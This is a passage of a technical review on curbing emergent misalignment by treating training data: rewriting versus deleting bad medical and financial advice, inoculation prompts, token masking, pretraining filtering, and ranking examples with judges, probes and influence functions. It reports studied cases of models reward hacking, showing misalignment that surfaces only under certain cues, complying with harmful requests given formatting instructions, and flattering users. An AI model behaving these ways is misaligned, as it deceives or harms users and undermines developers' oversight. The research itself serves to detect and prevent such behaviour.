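Anthropic has used ordinary inoculation prompts in reinforcement learning for production models. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that these prompts substantially reduced the emergent misalignment that otherwise follows from reward hacking. In that work, the model writes its reasoning before it is trained on both the reasoning and the answer. Dubiński and colleagues tested a supervised version of this training and found that including the reasoning lowers conditional misalignment, which appears only with certain cues, but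 does not remove it.

### Deleting and rewriting the same answers

Comparisons between deletion and rewriting are hard to interpret if each treatment gets different examples, so Epifano applied both to the same ones. His data combined 6,849 bad medical answers with the same number of ordinary chat examples. He put the bad answers in one random order and took the first 10%, 25% (the quarter mentioned earlier) and 50%, or 685, 1,712 and 3,425 answers, so each set contains the smaller ones. He trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each version of the data with three seeds. With the original data, the misalignment rate was 28.5%.

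| Share of bad answers treated | Rate after deletion | Rate after rewriting | Rewriting minus deletion, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% | −3.6 (p = 0.10) |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% | −7.3 (95% interval −13.2 to −1.5) |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% | −12.3 (95% interval −14.5 to −10.0) |

Three seeds are too few to settle the comparison at 10%, but the gap clearly grows with the share treated. Deleting half of the bad answers lowered the rate by only 2.2 points, which again suggests they are largely redundant.

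Part of the gap arises because Epifano repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of updates fixed. Deleting a quarter of the bad answers therefore reduces training on bad answers by only about 14%, while rewriting them reduces it by the full 25%. For half of the bad answers, the reductions are about 33% and 50%. But this cannot be the main explanation, because deleting half of the bad answers reduces exposure more than rewriting a quarter of them, yet the misalignment rate was 26.3% with deletion and 19.5% with rewriting.

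Rewording alone also does not seem to help. Epifano asked a model to paraphrase the 685 answers in the smallest set while keeping every claim, including the false ones. The misalignment rate was then 29.6%, slightly higher than with the original data, though the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.0 to +3.3 points. Substituting the correct answers that came with the dataset gave 25.1%, about the same as his own rewrites. The paraphrases did not match the original advice exactly, and one changed "often considered harmless" to "completely safe".

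Rewriting outperformed deletion in other settings too. With Gemma-4-12B-it and a quarter of the bad answers, rewriting gave a rate 5.1 points lower than deletion, which had practically no effect. On a dataset of risky financial advice, rewriting beat deletion by 14.9 points, with a wide interval of 3.4 to 26.4. Epifano also cites two studies with a similar pattern, one that swapped preference labels and one that swapped a Gemini model's training answers instead of dropping them.

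Epifano also trained the Qwen model on 605 demonstrations of reward hacking, mixed with as many ordinary examples. Its score for cheating on 150 new tasks rose from 20.9 to 63.5 out of 100. Deleting a quarter of the demonstrations changed the score by 0.2 points, whereas replacing them with honest answers lowered it by 21.0 points. Epifano had decided in advance to count only an effect above 21.3 points, half the increase caused by the bad data, so by his rule the result is unresolved. The model never became broadly misaligned, so the experiment only tests the effect of these changes on reward hacking.

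Rewriting also improved the model's medical answers. Epifano had a judge score the models' answers to 200 held-out medical questions on a 100-point scale. Rewriting a quarter of the bad training answers led to scores 17.3 points higher than using the original data and 12.9 points higher than deleting a quarter. Standard multiple-choice medical tests did not show these differences. On each pooled benchmark, all the models he tested scored within one point of the model before fine-tuning, even though their written advice was far worse. A developer who checks only such benchmarks could conclude that no treatment is needed.

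Epifano trained only a very small set of added weights in a single layer, and did not test full fine-tuning or larger models. One judge also found that 14 of the 1,712 rewrites were still mostly bad advice, and more failed a stricter test.

### Would any correct answers do?

The most serious objection to Epifano's conclusion is that rewriting both removes a bad answer and adds a good one, and perhaps adding any good answer would have the same effect. If so, there would be no reason to correct these particular examples. He tested this by deleting the same 1,712 bad answers and adding 1,712 new examples from elsewhere.

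| Change to the data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| Delete the bad answers | 26.8% |
| Delete them, add human answers on unrelated subjects | 26.3% |
| Delete them, add correct answers to new medical questions | 23.1% |
| Delete them, add model-written answers on unrelated subjects | 21.8% |
| Correct the bad answers | 19.5% |

The objection is partly right. Correct answers to new medical questions recovered about half of the advantage of rewriting over deletion. Epifano then repeated the comparison with three more seeds. Across all six seeds, the new answers did 3.8 points better than deletion and 5.1 points worse than rewriting. The gap between the new answers and rewriting was clear in the first three seeds but uncertain in the second three, so the benefit of correcting the answers to the original questions is probably real but could be small.

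The reward-hacking data supports the objection more strongly. Compared with simply deleting the demonstrations, replacing them with honest answers to other tasks lowered the cheating score by 22.2 points, about as much as correcting them did.

The unrelated questions came from Stack Exchange sites about home improvement, bicycles, the outdoors and pets. The people asking had accepted the human answers, so most were presumably sound, but these answers hardly changed the misalignment rate. A language model's rewrites of the same answers lowered it by a further 4.5 points, although scores from one of the three judge models did not confirm this difference. Correctness alone does not explain the result. Perhaps the rewrites sound more like a helpful assistant's answers, which would fit the persona account of Wang and colleagues. But telling the rewriter to answer as a careful, harm-avoiding assistant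 lowered the rate by only another 0.85 points, which Epifano counts as no meaningful difference.

Adding those safety-minded answers without deleting anything gave a rate of 22.7%. This achieved nearly two thirds of the effect of rewriting, and nobody had to find the bad examples. For a developer who cares only about broad misalignment, this is a strong argument against targeting individual examples.

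Medical quality is the better argument for correcting the original answers. Adding safety-minded answers on unrelated subjects did not clearly improve the model's performance on held-out medical questions. Adding correct answers to new medical questions did help, but the model still scored 6.6 points lower than with rewriting. A developer who needs good medical answers should therefore correct the original ones, or at least add good answers to other medical questions.

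### Repair after training

A developer may discover the problem only after the model is trained. In Epifano's experiment, the models trained on the original data had a misalignment rate of 28.5%. Epifano trained them for another 107 updates on one of three sets of 1,712 examples. Ordinary chat lowered the rate to 14.9%. Corrections of the bad answers lowered it to 2.4%, and correct answers to other medical questions lowered it to 2.5%, so using the original questions made no real difference here.

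The same corrections brought the rate down only to 19.5% when used during training. They had a much larger effect after training, most likely because the bad answers no longer counteracted them. Medical quality also improved, but remained 10.5 points below that of the model before any fine-tuning.

It is unclear how fully later training on harmless data removes misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless chat examples. Afterward, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure code data, 0.41% of answers were misaligned. That is low, but several times the rate without the cue, and most of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions.

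Deleting or rewriting only part of the bad data carries a greater risk. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with harmless chat. When 20% of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o looked well aligned on the standard questions, but the Python cue raised misalignment to 22.3%. Epifano did not test for this, so his low rates show only that the model behaves better on ordinary questions. A developer would still need to try prompts that resemble the remaining bad examples.

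### Treating single tokens

*Masking* the loss on chosen tokens is more selective than deleting an answer. The tokens stay in the text as context for what follows, but the model isn't trained to produce them.

Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, applied this to the same 6,849 bad medical answers that Epifano used. They first needed to know which tokens matter. For each token they took a model already fine-tuned on the bad advice and calculated

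log P(token | fine-tuned model) − log P(token | original model)

A high score means fine-tuning made the token much more likely. In a Llama model, the top-scoring tokens included few medical terms and many words of unjustified certainty, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe". New, smaller models were then fine-tuned with the highest-scoring 40% of tokens masked.

| Model | No masking | Random 40% masked | Top 40% masked |
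|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.6% | 8.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.5% | 6.4% | 0.1% |

The drop in misalignment is large, but the random mask is a weak comparison. The top 10% of tokens account for half of the increase in log-probability, so the top 40% must account for most of it, while a random 40% accounts for roughly 40%. Masking the top tokens may work largely because it stops most of the learning. The masked Llama model's coherence score was also almost the same as before fine-tuning. A fairer control would mask random tokens whose probability under the model is as low as that of the top tokens. Masud and Parvez leave this for future work.

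The paper argues that the model did learn the medical content. Masking the top tokens raised *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, to 3.7 times its level under random masking for words of certainty, but to only 1.3 times for medical terms. However, the test used held-back answers that were also bad advice. A model could predict the medical vocabulary in those answers without being able to give good advice, so we don't know whether these models would be of any use to patients. Each version also had only one run, and the method requires a model that has already learned from the bad data.

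Rathi and Radford used token filtering to keep medical knowledge out of a model, with little loss of biology knowledge. Their target was more clear-cut, because whether a word is medical depends little on what a model learns from it. Masking only the loss on medical words keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model still processes those words and may build up some understanding of them. Their placeholder variant replaces the words, which prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

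The placeholder was also harder to undo. The researchers trained the filtered models on medical text, as someone trying to restore the knowledge might. At the largest size, the model trained with the placeholder needed 13 times as much text to recover normal performance as a model whose medical knowledge they had suppressed after training with a standard unlearning method. Masking alone required about three times as much text as unlearning.

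Token filtering takes a lot of work to set up because it needs labels for individual words. Rathi and Radford used a 9-billion-parameter model's internal features to label a sample, then trained a much smaller classifier on those labels to process the rest. If the classifier is poor, lowering its threshold catches more of the medical text but also removes more harmless text. In their experiments, lowering the threshold kept filtering effective when there was enough pretraining compute. For a fine-tuning set of a few thousand answers, rewriting is usually simpler.

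### Filtering or rephrasing pretraining text

The choice between removing and rewriting also arises in pretraining, where the examples are web pages. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of pages, taught each model to refuse harmful requests, and then fine-tuned it on maths problems, which tends to weaken such safety training. They measured the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

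When the model was trained on unfiltered text, 38.8% of the requests succeeded. Training on only the pages that scored 0 raised the share to 43.8%. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful material does not learn how to respond to it. They then had a language model rephrase pages that scored 1 to 3, adding context and explaining the risks. It turned one page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. Adding the rephrased pages to the safe ones lowered the success rate to 33.6%. Adding refusals based on the worst pages lowered it to 25.1%, and adding texts on why such things are wrong lowered it to 20.0%.

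This result agrees with Epifano's finding that replacing bad text does more than deleting it. The comparison here is less controlled, though, because each step also changed how much text of each kind the model saw.

Maini and colleagues also tried something close to an inoculation prompt. They inserted a warning token at random places in harmful pages, and when the model was in use they steered it away from continuations likely to produce that token. This lowered the success rate to about 8%. The rate was about 30% when they introduced the token only in fine-tuning, so the token seems to work much better when it is included from the start of training.

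Rathi and Radford's results seem to suggest the opposite, because removing medical text made their models easier to control. They trained models to refuse medical questions but answer others. Models with the placeholder refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without noticeably refusing more of the others. Rathi and Radford explain the difference by arguing that a model can refuse medical questions just by telling unfamiliar material from familiar material, whereas to handle toxic text it has to judge how ordinary words are being used, and it needs examples to do that. If they are right, removal suits knowledge a model should not have, and rewriting is better for behaviour it should change. Rewriting would therefore suit a model that is meant to give medical advice but gives bad advice.

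Document filtering did much worse in the same test. Models trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Removing whole documents may therefore make a model harder to control, even when the intervention targets knowledge.

### When each treatment fits

The choice is harder when an example contains both good and bad behavior. Removing well-documented code with a security hole would also remove the documentation. A rewrite can fix the hole and keep the comments, if the rewriter understands the code and is told to preserve its style. An inoculation prompt that asks for insecure code keeps the whole answer, but the model may write insecure code when a user's request resembles that prompt.

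Epifano did not test inoculation prompts, so the evidence for choosing between a prompt and a rewrite is indirect. In Wichers and colleagues' restaurant experiment, the best prompt recovered most, but not all, of the accuracy a model gets from data without the misleading pattern. This suggests correct answers are better when a developer can get them, and a prompt is a good substitute when they are too expensive or nobody knows them.

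| Treatment | When it fits | What it keeps | What it loses or risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompt | Mixed examples with a trait that the developer can describe, when correct answers are scarce | The question and the whole answer, including the desired trait | The undesired trait can return under similar prompts |
| Rewrite | Bad or mixed examples of the job the model has to do, when someone can write and check a correct answer | The question, and the desired trait if the rewriter preserves it | The original wording; errors in the new answers |
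| Removal | Examples with nothing worth learning, when the developer can find nearly all of them | The rest of the data | The desired trait in mixed examples; little effect if many similar examples remain |
| Masking or filtering tokens | Long texts in which the harmful part is a recognisable set of words, especially unwanted knowledge | The rest of each text | Needs labels for single tokens; evidence only from small models |
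| Adding correct answers to other questions | Bad examples that nobody can locate, or a model that has already finished training | All of the original data | Smaller gains on the task if the subject is different; misalignment may remain behind cues |

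## Ranking examples by harmfulness or influence

A developer who cannot intervene on every example usually scores each one and intervenes on those with the highest scores. The score may be a judge model's rating of how bad the example is, a measure of how closely the model's activations on the example match those linked to the bad behaviour, or an estimate of how the finished model would change if the example were removed. These scores often rank examples differently, and the developer can only find out which ranking is useful by retraining the model.

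### Judges and safety classifiers

The judge models that rate a finished model's answers can also rate training examples. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, used GPT-5-mini to score the toxicity of each answer in a dataset from 0 to 100. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, used a scale from −5 to 5. They told the judge to ignore an example's topic and look for habits in the answer that could indirectly encourage the behaviour.

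A safety classifier is a model trained to label texts as safe or unsafe. Paulo and colleagues used WildGuard, an open classifier for user requests and model answers, to rank their examples of bad career advice. WildGuard labels all of these examples unsafe, so they ranked the examples by the probability WildGuard assigns to that label, which varies between examples.

Judges and classifiers can score examples before any training and without access to the model's weights, so an example gets the same score whichever model the developer is about to train.

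### Activation probes

As a model processes a text, each layer produces a vector of numbers, called *activations*, for each token. Texts that share a feature, such as compliance with a harmful request, tend to shift the activations in a similar direction. A *probe* is one such direction, and an example scores highly if its activations point the same way.

Xiao and Aranguri used a probe on preference data, in which each example is a prompt with an accepted and a rejected answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to make the accepted answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The open OLMo 2 models are available in versions from before and after DPO. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model complied with some harmful requests that it had refused before, but only if the request included a formatting instruction. When asked to write a message spreading false information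 about a competitor, both versions refused every time. When "(no more than 50 words)" was added to the request, the later version complied in 95 of 100 attempts.

The researchers scored the training pairs as follows:

1. They found 150 prompts on which the earlier version refused and the later one complied. They ran both answers through the earlier version, averaged the activations for each answer, and subtracted the average for the refusal from the average for the compliant answer. The mean of these 150 differences is the probe, b.
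2. For each training pair i, they subtracted the average activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one, which gives a vector dᵢ.
3. The score is the *cosine similarity* of the two vectors, b·dᵢ / (‖b‖ ‖dᵢ‖). It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

The subtraction cancels much of what the two answers have in common, such as their subject. In the top-scoring pairs, which scored about 0.59, the accepted answer complied with a crude or sexual request and the rejected one refused. In the lowest-scoring pairs, which scored about −0.6, the accepted answer refused and the rejected one complied. To check that the probe captured the right behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri added it to the activations of the earlier version of the model as it answered. That version then complied more often with harmful requests that had a formatting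 instruction, but hardly more often with those that had none.

Averaging over a whole answer also adds noise. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2026) points out that unsafe texts also contain ordinary words, which blur comparisons based on activations or gradients. Its method reduces this noise before comparing texts, and it improved detection of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) and gender bias.

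### Influence functions

Influence functions, which came up earlier as a way to estimate the effect of removing a group, start from a single example. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the derivation. Suppose we add a small extra weight ε to the loss on example i and train until the total loss is at its minimum. The trained weights θ now depend on ε, and at ε = 0 they change at the rate

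dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

An outcome f depends on the weights, so by the chain rule it changes at the rate

Iᵢ = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

This number is the influence of example i on f. The term −∇ℓᵢ(θ) is the direction in which training on the example moves the weights. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, measures how sharply the loss over all the data curves in each direction, so multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks the movement where the curvature is high. ∇f(θ) measures how f changes as the weights move in each direction. If f measures misalignment, a positive influence means that training on the example makes the model more misaligned. Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the estimated effect of removal is −Iᵢ/n.

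The formula needs an outcome with a gradient, and a judge's rating of a finished answer has none. Paulo and colleagues got round this with a method from reinforcement learning. They sampled ten answers to each test question from the misaligned model and had a judge rate them. The gradient is then

∇f = Σ (r − r̄) ∇log P(answer | question)

where r is how misaligned an answer is and r̄ is the average for that question. Subtracting the average gives aligned and misaligned answers opposite signs. What they share, such as being in English or giving advice, largely cancels out.

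### EK-FAC and gradient similarity

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights that is about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) on models of up to 52 billion parameters. It simplifies the Hessian in four steps:

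1. *Make it invertible.* Training normally stops before the loss reaches a minimum, so H may have negative or zero curvature in some directions. EK-FAC approximates G + λI instead, where G is a related matrix that never has negative curvature and λ is a small positive constant.
2. *Separate the layers.* The method ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer.
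3. *Factor each block.* For a single token, the gradient for a layer's weights is the product of the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs. If these two are independent, the block splits into a matrix A for the inputs and a matrix S for the output gradients. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while A and S together have 34 million.
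4. *Correct the strengths.* A and S determine a set of directions and a curvature along each. EK-FAC keeps the directions but replaces each curvature with the average squared gradient measured along that direction.

To apply the inverse to the outcome's gradient, the program only has to divide the gradient's component along each direction by the curvature in that direction plus λ. It does this once, then takes the dot product of the result with each training example's gradient.

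Gradient similarity is a simpler method that ignores curvature by replacing H with the identity matrix. It scores each example by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the outcome's gradient, with the sign set so that a high score means more misalignment. Paulo and colleagues compressed the gradients with random projections to save memory. Their rankings by gradient similarity worked almost as well as those by EK-FAC.

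### Accuracy against retraining

The derivation assumes that training ends at a unique minimum, which is not true of a large neural network. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions for such networks are a poor match for the results of retraining. They treat the scores as estimates of a more local change, in which the model stays close to its current weights and outputs. They expect the scores to miss large reorganisations during training. This limitation could matter for emergent misalignment if the misalignment involves a sudden switch to a different persona.

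In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) measured the problem using the same software library as Paulo and colleagues. They retrained GPT-2, a small language model, 400 times on altered versions of a dataset of Wikipedia text. For each of 50 test texts, they compared the outcomes with the sums of the examples' scores.

| Method | How it treats the training run | Rank correlation with retraining |
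|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through every update | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Divides the run into a few segments and approximates each | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Uses only the final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Uses only the final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

All four methods predict the effect of a group by adding up single-example scores. MAGIC's predictions are almost perfect, so interactions between examples cannot explain EK-FAC's low correlation here. Most of EK-FAC's error must come from approximating training.

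Quirke and colleagues recommend the method closest to exact differentiation that the developer's resources allow. MAGIC requires control of the training run, since it has to save or recompute the model's intermediate states, but Quirke and colleagues were able to apply it to a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on biology texts. They used a test of hazardous biological knowledge as the outcome. Removing the most influential 10% of tokens raised the loss on this test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

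A correlation of 0.26 is too low to justify a decision about any single example, but a ranking that weak can still be useful if the examples at the top differ, on average, from those at the bottom.

### Unequal examples of bad career advice

Paulo and colleagues tested this on the bad career advice from Wang and colleagues, using 5,900 examples for training and holding back 100. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, for one pass through the data. After each change to the dataset, they trained 12 models, one for each combination of four sets of starting weights and three orderings of the data. A judge rated ten answers to each test question from 0 to 9, and the researchers counted answers scoring below 3 as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, the judge rated more than 95% of the model's answers as aligned. Training on all the bad advice produced the misalignment rate of about 45% mentioned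 earlier.

| Fifth of the examples removed | Ranked by EK-FAC influence | Ranked by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | About 40% | No significant change |
| Lowest scores | Almost 55% | About 47% |
| Random | About 45% | About 45% |

With EK-FAC, the choice of examples made a difference of almost 15 points. Repeating examples to restore the number of updates hardly changed the result, so it did not depend on the amount of training. The researchers calculated influence from the same questions they used for testing, which risked circularity, but scores based on only half the questions worked about as well on the full set.

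Removing bad advice can make a model worse. A model trained only on the least influential examples still becomes misaligned, but these examples may dilute the effect of the stronger ones. In support of this, training on a random 5% of the data produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it.

The misalignment rate depended heavily on which 5% of the data (about 295 examples) the researchers used for training. It was up to 60% with one selected subset and only 20% with another. A single pass of training on 1% of the data, or 59 examples, had little effect. When the researchers repeated those examples to match the number of updates in a full training run, the most influential 1% produced most of the misalignment seen with the full dataset, and the least influential 1% produced hardly any.

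These experiments compare only the two ends of the ranking. They would give the same results if a few examples were very harmful, a few counteracted the harm, and the rest were all alike. Paulo and colleagues therefore sorted the data by influence, divided it into ten equal bins, and trained separate models on each. The misalignment rate was about 20 points above the random baseline for the most influential bin and 20 points below it for the least influential. The rate generally rose with influence across the whole range, though not at every step. WildGuard's ranking produced a similar but mostly weaker trend.

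The researchers could not fully explain what makes an example influential. Its length and training loss predicted its influence little or not at all. They had a judge rate each example for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Influence correlated moderately with wrongness and overconfidence, but choosing training data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence.

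The published examples fit this pattern. One of the most influential answers tells a would-be software developer that the Go programming language is used only for games, and suggests COBOL or a certificate in typewriting. One of the least influential tells a business analyst moving into sales to read about negotiation, watch films about selling and practise pitches on friends, most of which is not bad advice. The pattern also agrees with Masud and Parvez's finding that bad medical advice contains words of unjustified certainty.

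As a safety measure, the result is modest, since the model still gave misaligned answers 40% of the time without the most influential fifth.

### When a near-perfect classifier ranks poorly

WildGuard did poorly on career advice even though it can recognise bad advice. Paulo and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of half good and half bad advice, and measured how well each score separated the two. They used the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. WildGuard had an AUC of 0.9998 and EK-FAC one of 0.9171. Out of 10,000 pairs, WildGuard would put about two in the wrong order and EK-FAC about 830. But removing the fifth of examples that EK-FAC scored highest led to slightly less misalignment than removing WildGuard's top fifth, which contained more bad advice.

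The AUC compares bad examples only with good ones, so shuffling the bad examples' scores among themselves wouldn't change it. In this mixture, half of the examples are bad and the developer removes a fifth of the total, so even a perfect classifier removes only two-fifths of the bad ones. Which two-fifths it removes depends on how it ranks the bad examples against each other, and training a classifier to answer yes or no does little to get that ranking right.

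The number of examples removed therefore affects which score works best. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless chats and removed the 6,000 highest-scoring examples, enough to cover all the bad advice.

| Score | Share of the bad advice removed | Misalignment rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
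| Activation similarity | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Judge | 97% | 0.0% |

The judge did best because, with this budget, the developer only has to separate good advice from bad. Activation similarity compares how fine-tuning shifted the model's activations on each training example with how it shifted them on the test questions. This method removed slightly less bad advice than EK-FAC, but the resulting misalignment rate was half as high, presumably because the examples it removed were more harmful.

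EK-FAC did much worse here than in the mixture that Paulo and colleagues used, and it isn't clear why. A developer who can remove all the bad data should start with a judge. Influence scores are worth considering when the developer can remove only part of the bad data, or when all the data is bad. Either way, the undesired trait needs to be fairly specific, because none of these scores clearly beat random removal for most of the broad assistant habits that Rosser and Lee studied.

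### Rankings across models

If the same examples were most harmful to every model, a developer could calculate influence once on a small model and reuse the ranking. Paulo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning ten Qwen and Llama models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on the same kinds of advice. All ten became misaligned. When they calculated influence separately for each model, removing the most influential fifth of the examples led to less misalignment in every model than removing the least influential fifth.

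The models only partly agreed on which examples those were. For car advice, the rank correlations between most pairs of models were between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and educational advice, some were negative. Two runs of the same model with different seeds gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation explains only a small part of the disagreement.

The retraining results were more favourable to borrowed scores than the correlations were. When the researchers filtered OLMo's data using scores from another model, the effect was usually in the right direction but smaller than with OLMo's own scores. Scores from the same model family did not transfer consistently better than those from other families. Borrowed scores are therefore a reasonable first filter, but a developer who needs the best ranking should calculate it on the model to be trained. Judges and classifiers are also limited,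 because they don't take account of which model is being trained.

### Removing and swapping preference pairs

Xiao and Aranguri tested their probe on the data that had caused OLMo 2's behaviour, about 378,000 preference pairs. Unlike the datasets above, this one had no deliberately added harmful examples. They changed the data, repeated the DPO stage, and tested the model on 120 real user prompts that combined a harmful request with a formatting instruction.

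| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 pairs with the highest probe scores | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

Like a rewrite, swapping turns a pair that rewards compliance into one that rewards refusal. It suits these pairs because many of them look mislabelled. The dataset's creators had GPT-4o grade several answers to each prompt and accepted the highest-graded one, even if it complied with a request that another answer had refused.

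Removal and swapping both made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. Removal did not noticeably affect its maths or its ability to follow instructions, but swapping slightly lowered its score on school maths problems.

The 84% is not directly comparable with the other figures. Removing four source models drops every pair in which any of them wrote an answer. If all 20 models had contributed equally and each pair came from two different models, this would be about 37% of the data, compared with 8% for the 30,000 pairs. Different ranking methods also picked different sets of four. The most effective set came from a variant of the probe that compares each pair with the 150 difference vectors separately and keeps the highest similarity.

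Xiao and Aranguri compared the probe with two other rankings. One used GPT-5-mini to rate how much more toxic the accepted answer was than the rejected one. The other used LESS, a gradient-similarity method that averages scores over several points in training. The probe gave the largest reduction when they removed 30,000 pairs, but it did worse than both alternatives when they removed 3,000, the smallest of the three amounts they tested. Because the best ranking can depend on how many examples are treated, developers should compare rankings at the number they intend to treat.

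Goodfire, the interpretability company that published this work, later used activations to predict, before training, what models would learn from preference data. Its *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) analysed about 260,000 preference pairs and reports that the predictions explained 90% of the variation in what models learned (R² = 0.9). The method traced a loss of safety to jailbreaks in fictional settings. It also found an increase in flattery, mainly in replies to nonsensical physics questions, that an ordinary flattery test had missed. The company's fixes removed only part of this flattery. Goodfire is building the method into a commercial product, so independent tests would be valuable.

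### Measuring influence on a concept

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, combine probes with influence functions. They keep the influence formula but replace the usual outcome, the probability of a particular answer, with v·a(x), the extent to which the model's activations on a test input x point along a probe v for a trait such as "evil". They argue that influence on a particular answer often picks out training examples that merely share its vocabulary. For an answer about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy, ordinary influence functions picked out training data on legal terms and tax relief, while concept influence picked out data on crime and conspiracy theories.

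If we replace the Hessian with the identity matrix and make some further simplifications, the formula becomes roughly

v·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where y is the training answer and y′ is the answer the model would already give. This has the same form as Xiao and Aranguri's score, with the rejected answer in place of y′. Leaving out y′ gives an even simpler score, v·a(x, y), called a *vector filter*.

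Kowal and colleagues tested these scores on four datasets that were half harmless and half bad. Concept influence generally reduced the "evil" trait in a Qwen model the most. The simpler scores did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice. They were less reliable otherwise, and the vector filter sometimes failed completely on incorrect answers to maths problems.

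On a dataset of human-written conversations, though, the vector filter did best. A model trained on the 5% of the data that the filter ranked safest matched one trained on the full dataset on a test of conversation skills, and its "evil" score was 0.8 out of 100 instead of 2.3. Since both scores are low, this is stronger evidence that the model needed little data than that the filter prevented much harm.

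### Scoring costs

Xiao and Aranguri estimated the cost of scoring all 378,000 pairs. The probe took about 12 hours on one H100 graphics processor and cost $30. LESS took 128 hours and cost $320, and the judge cost $500 in fees.

The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. To find their 150 prompts, the researchers started with 8,000 and had each version of the model answer every prompt 100 times with a formatting instruction and 100 times without one. GPT-5-mini rated all 3.2 million answers, whereas covering the accepted and rejected answers in the whole dataset took only 756,000 ratings. A probe is therefore much cheaper only if the developer already has good examples of the behaviour or can reuse the probe on other datasets.

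Kowal and colleagues timed four methods on 1,000 training examples. The vector filter took 57 seconds, and the version that subtracts the model's own answer took 142. Ordinary influence functions took 1,161 seconds and concept influence 1,170, not counting the time to approximate and invert the Hessian. Rosser and Lee needed about two hours on eight H200 processors to calculate EK-FAC scores for 25,000 examples.

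These differences hardly matter for a fine-tuning set of 6,000 examples. A judge would cost about $8 at the price Xiao and Aranguri paid per pair. Influence scores would take roughly two hours at the speed Kowal and colleagues measured, plus the time to compute the Hessian, but they also generally require a model already trained on the bad data. Checking any ranking takes several more training runs. The price and speed of scoring become important with hundreds of thousands of examples, or when the developer wants to screen data before paying for any training.

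### Why a harm score is not a benefit score

A judge or classifier measures how bad an example is, and a probe measures how much it resembles the bad behaviour. An influence function comes closer to measuring the effect of a treatment, but the treatment is removal. The estimated effects of other treatments contain an extra term:

| Treatment | Estimated effect on the outcome, times n |
|---|---|
| Removal | ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(y given x) |
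| Rewrite | ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ [∇ℓ(y given x) − ∇ℓ(y′ given x)] |
| Inoculation prompt | ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ [∇ℓ(y given x) − ∇ℓ(y given p and x)] |

Here x is the question, y the bad answer, y′ the corrected answer and p the inoculation prompt. A rewrite removes the effect of the bad answer and adds the effect of the corrected one. An inoculation prompt removes the effect of the bad answer in its ordinary context and adds the effect of the same answer after the prompt. Ranking examples by the effect of removing them gives the right order for another treatment only if the added effect is about the same for every example, or rises and falls with the effect of removal.

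Suppose that removing example A would lower the misalignment rate by 0.02 points and removing example B would lower it by 0.01. The corrected answer to A is too generic to teach the model anything, but the corrected answer to B would lower the rate by a further 0.03 points. Replacing the original answer with the corrected one would therefore lower the rate by 0.02 points for A and 0.04 for B. A developer with time to correct only one answer should choose B, although A has twice the influence. US Bank had a similar problem when it mailed the customers who were most likely to buy, rather than those the mailing was most likely to persuade.

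Influence functions could also estimate the extra term, once someone has written the corrected answers or chosen the prompt. But the estimate would be prone to the same errors as the removal score, and none of the experiments above tested a ranking based on it. Xiao and Aranguri used the same 30,000 pairs for removal and for swapping. Swapping worked better, but swapping a different 30,000 might have worked even better.

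## Checking whether any subset of examples is responsible

Any scoring method ranks some examples highest, even when no example matters more than the rest. Before targeting individual examples, a developer should therefore check whether the undesired trait comes from an identifiable part of the data.

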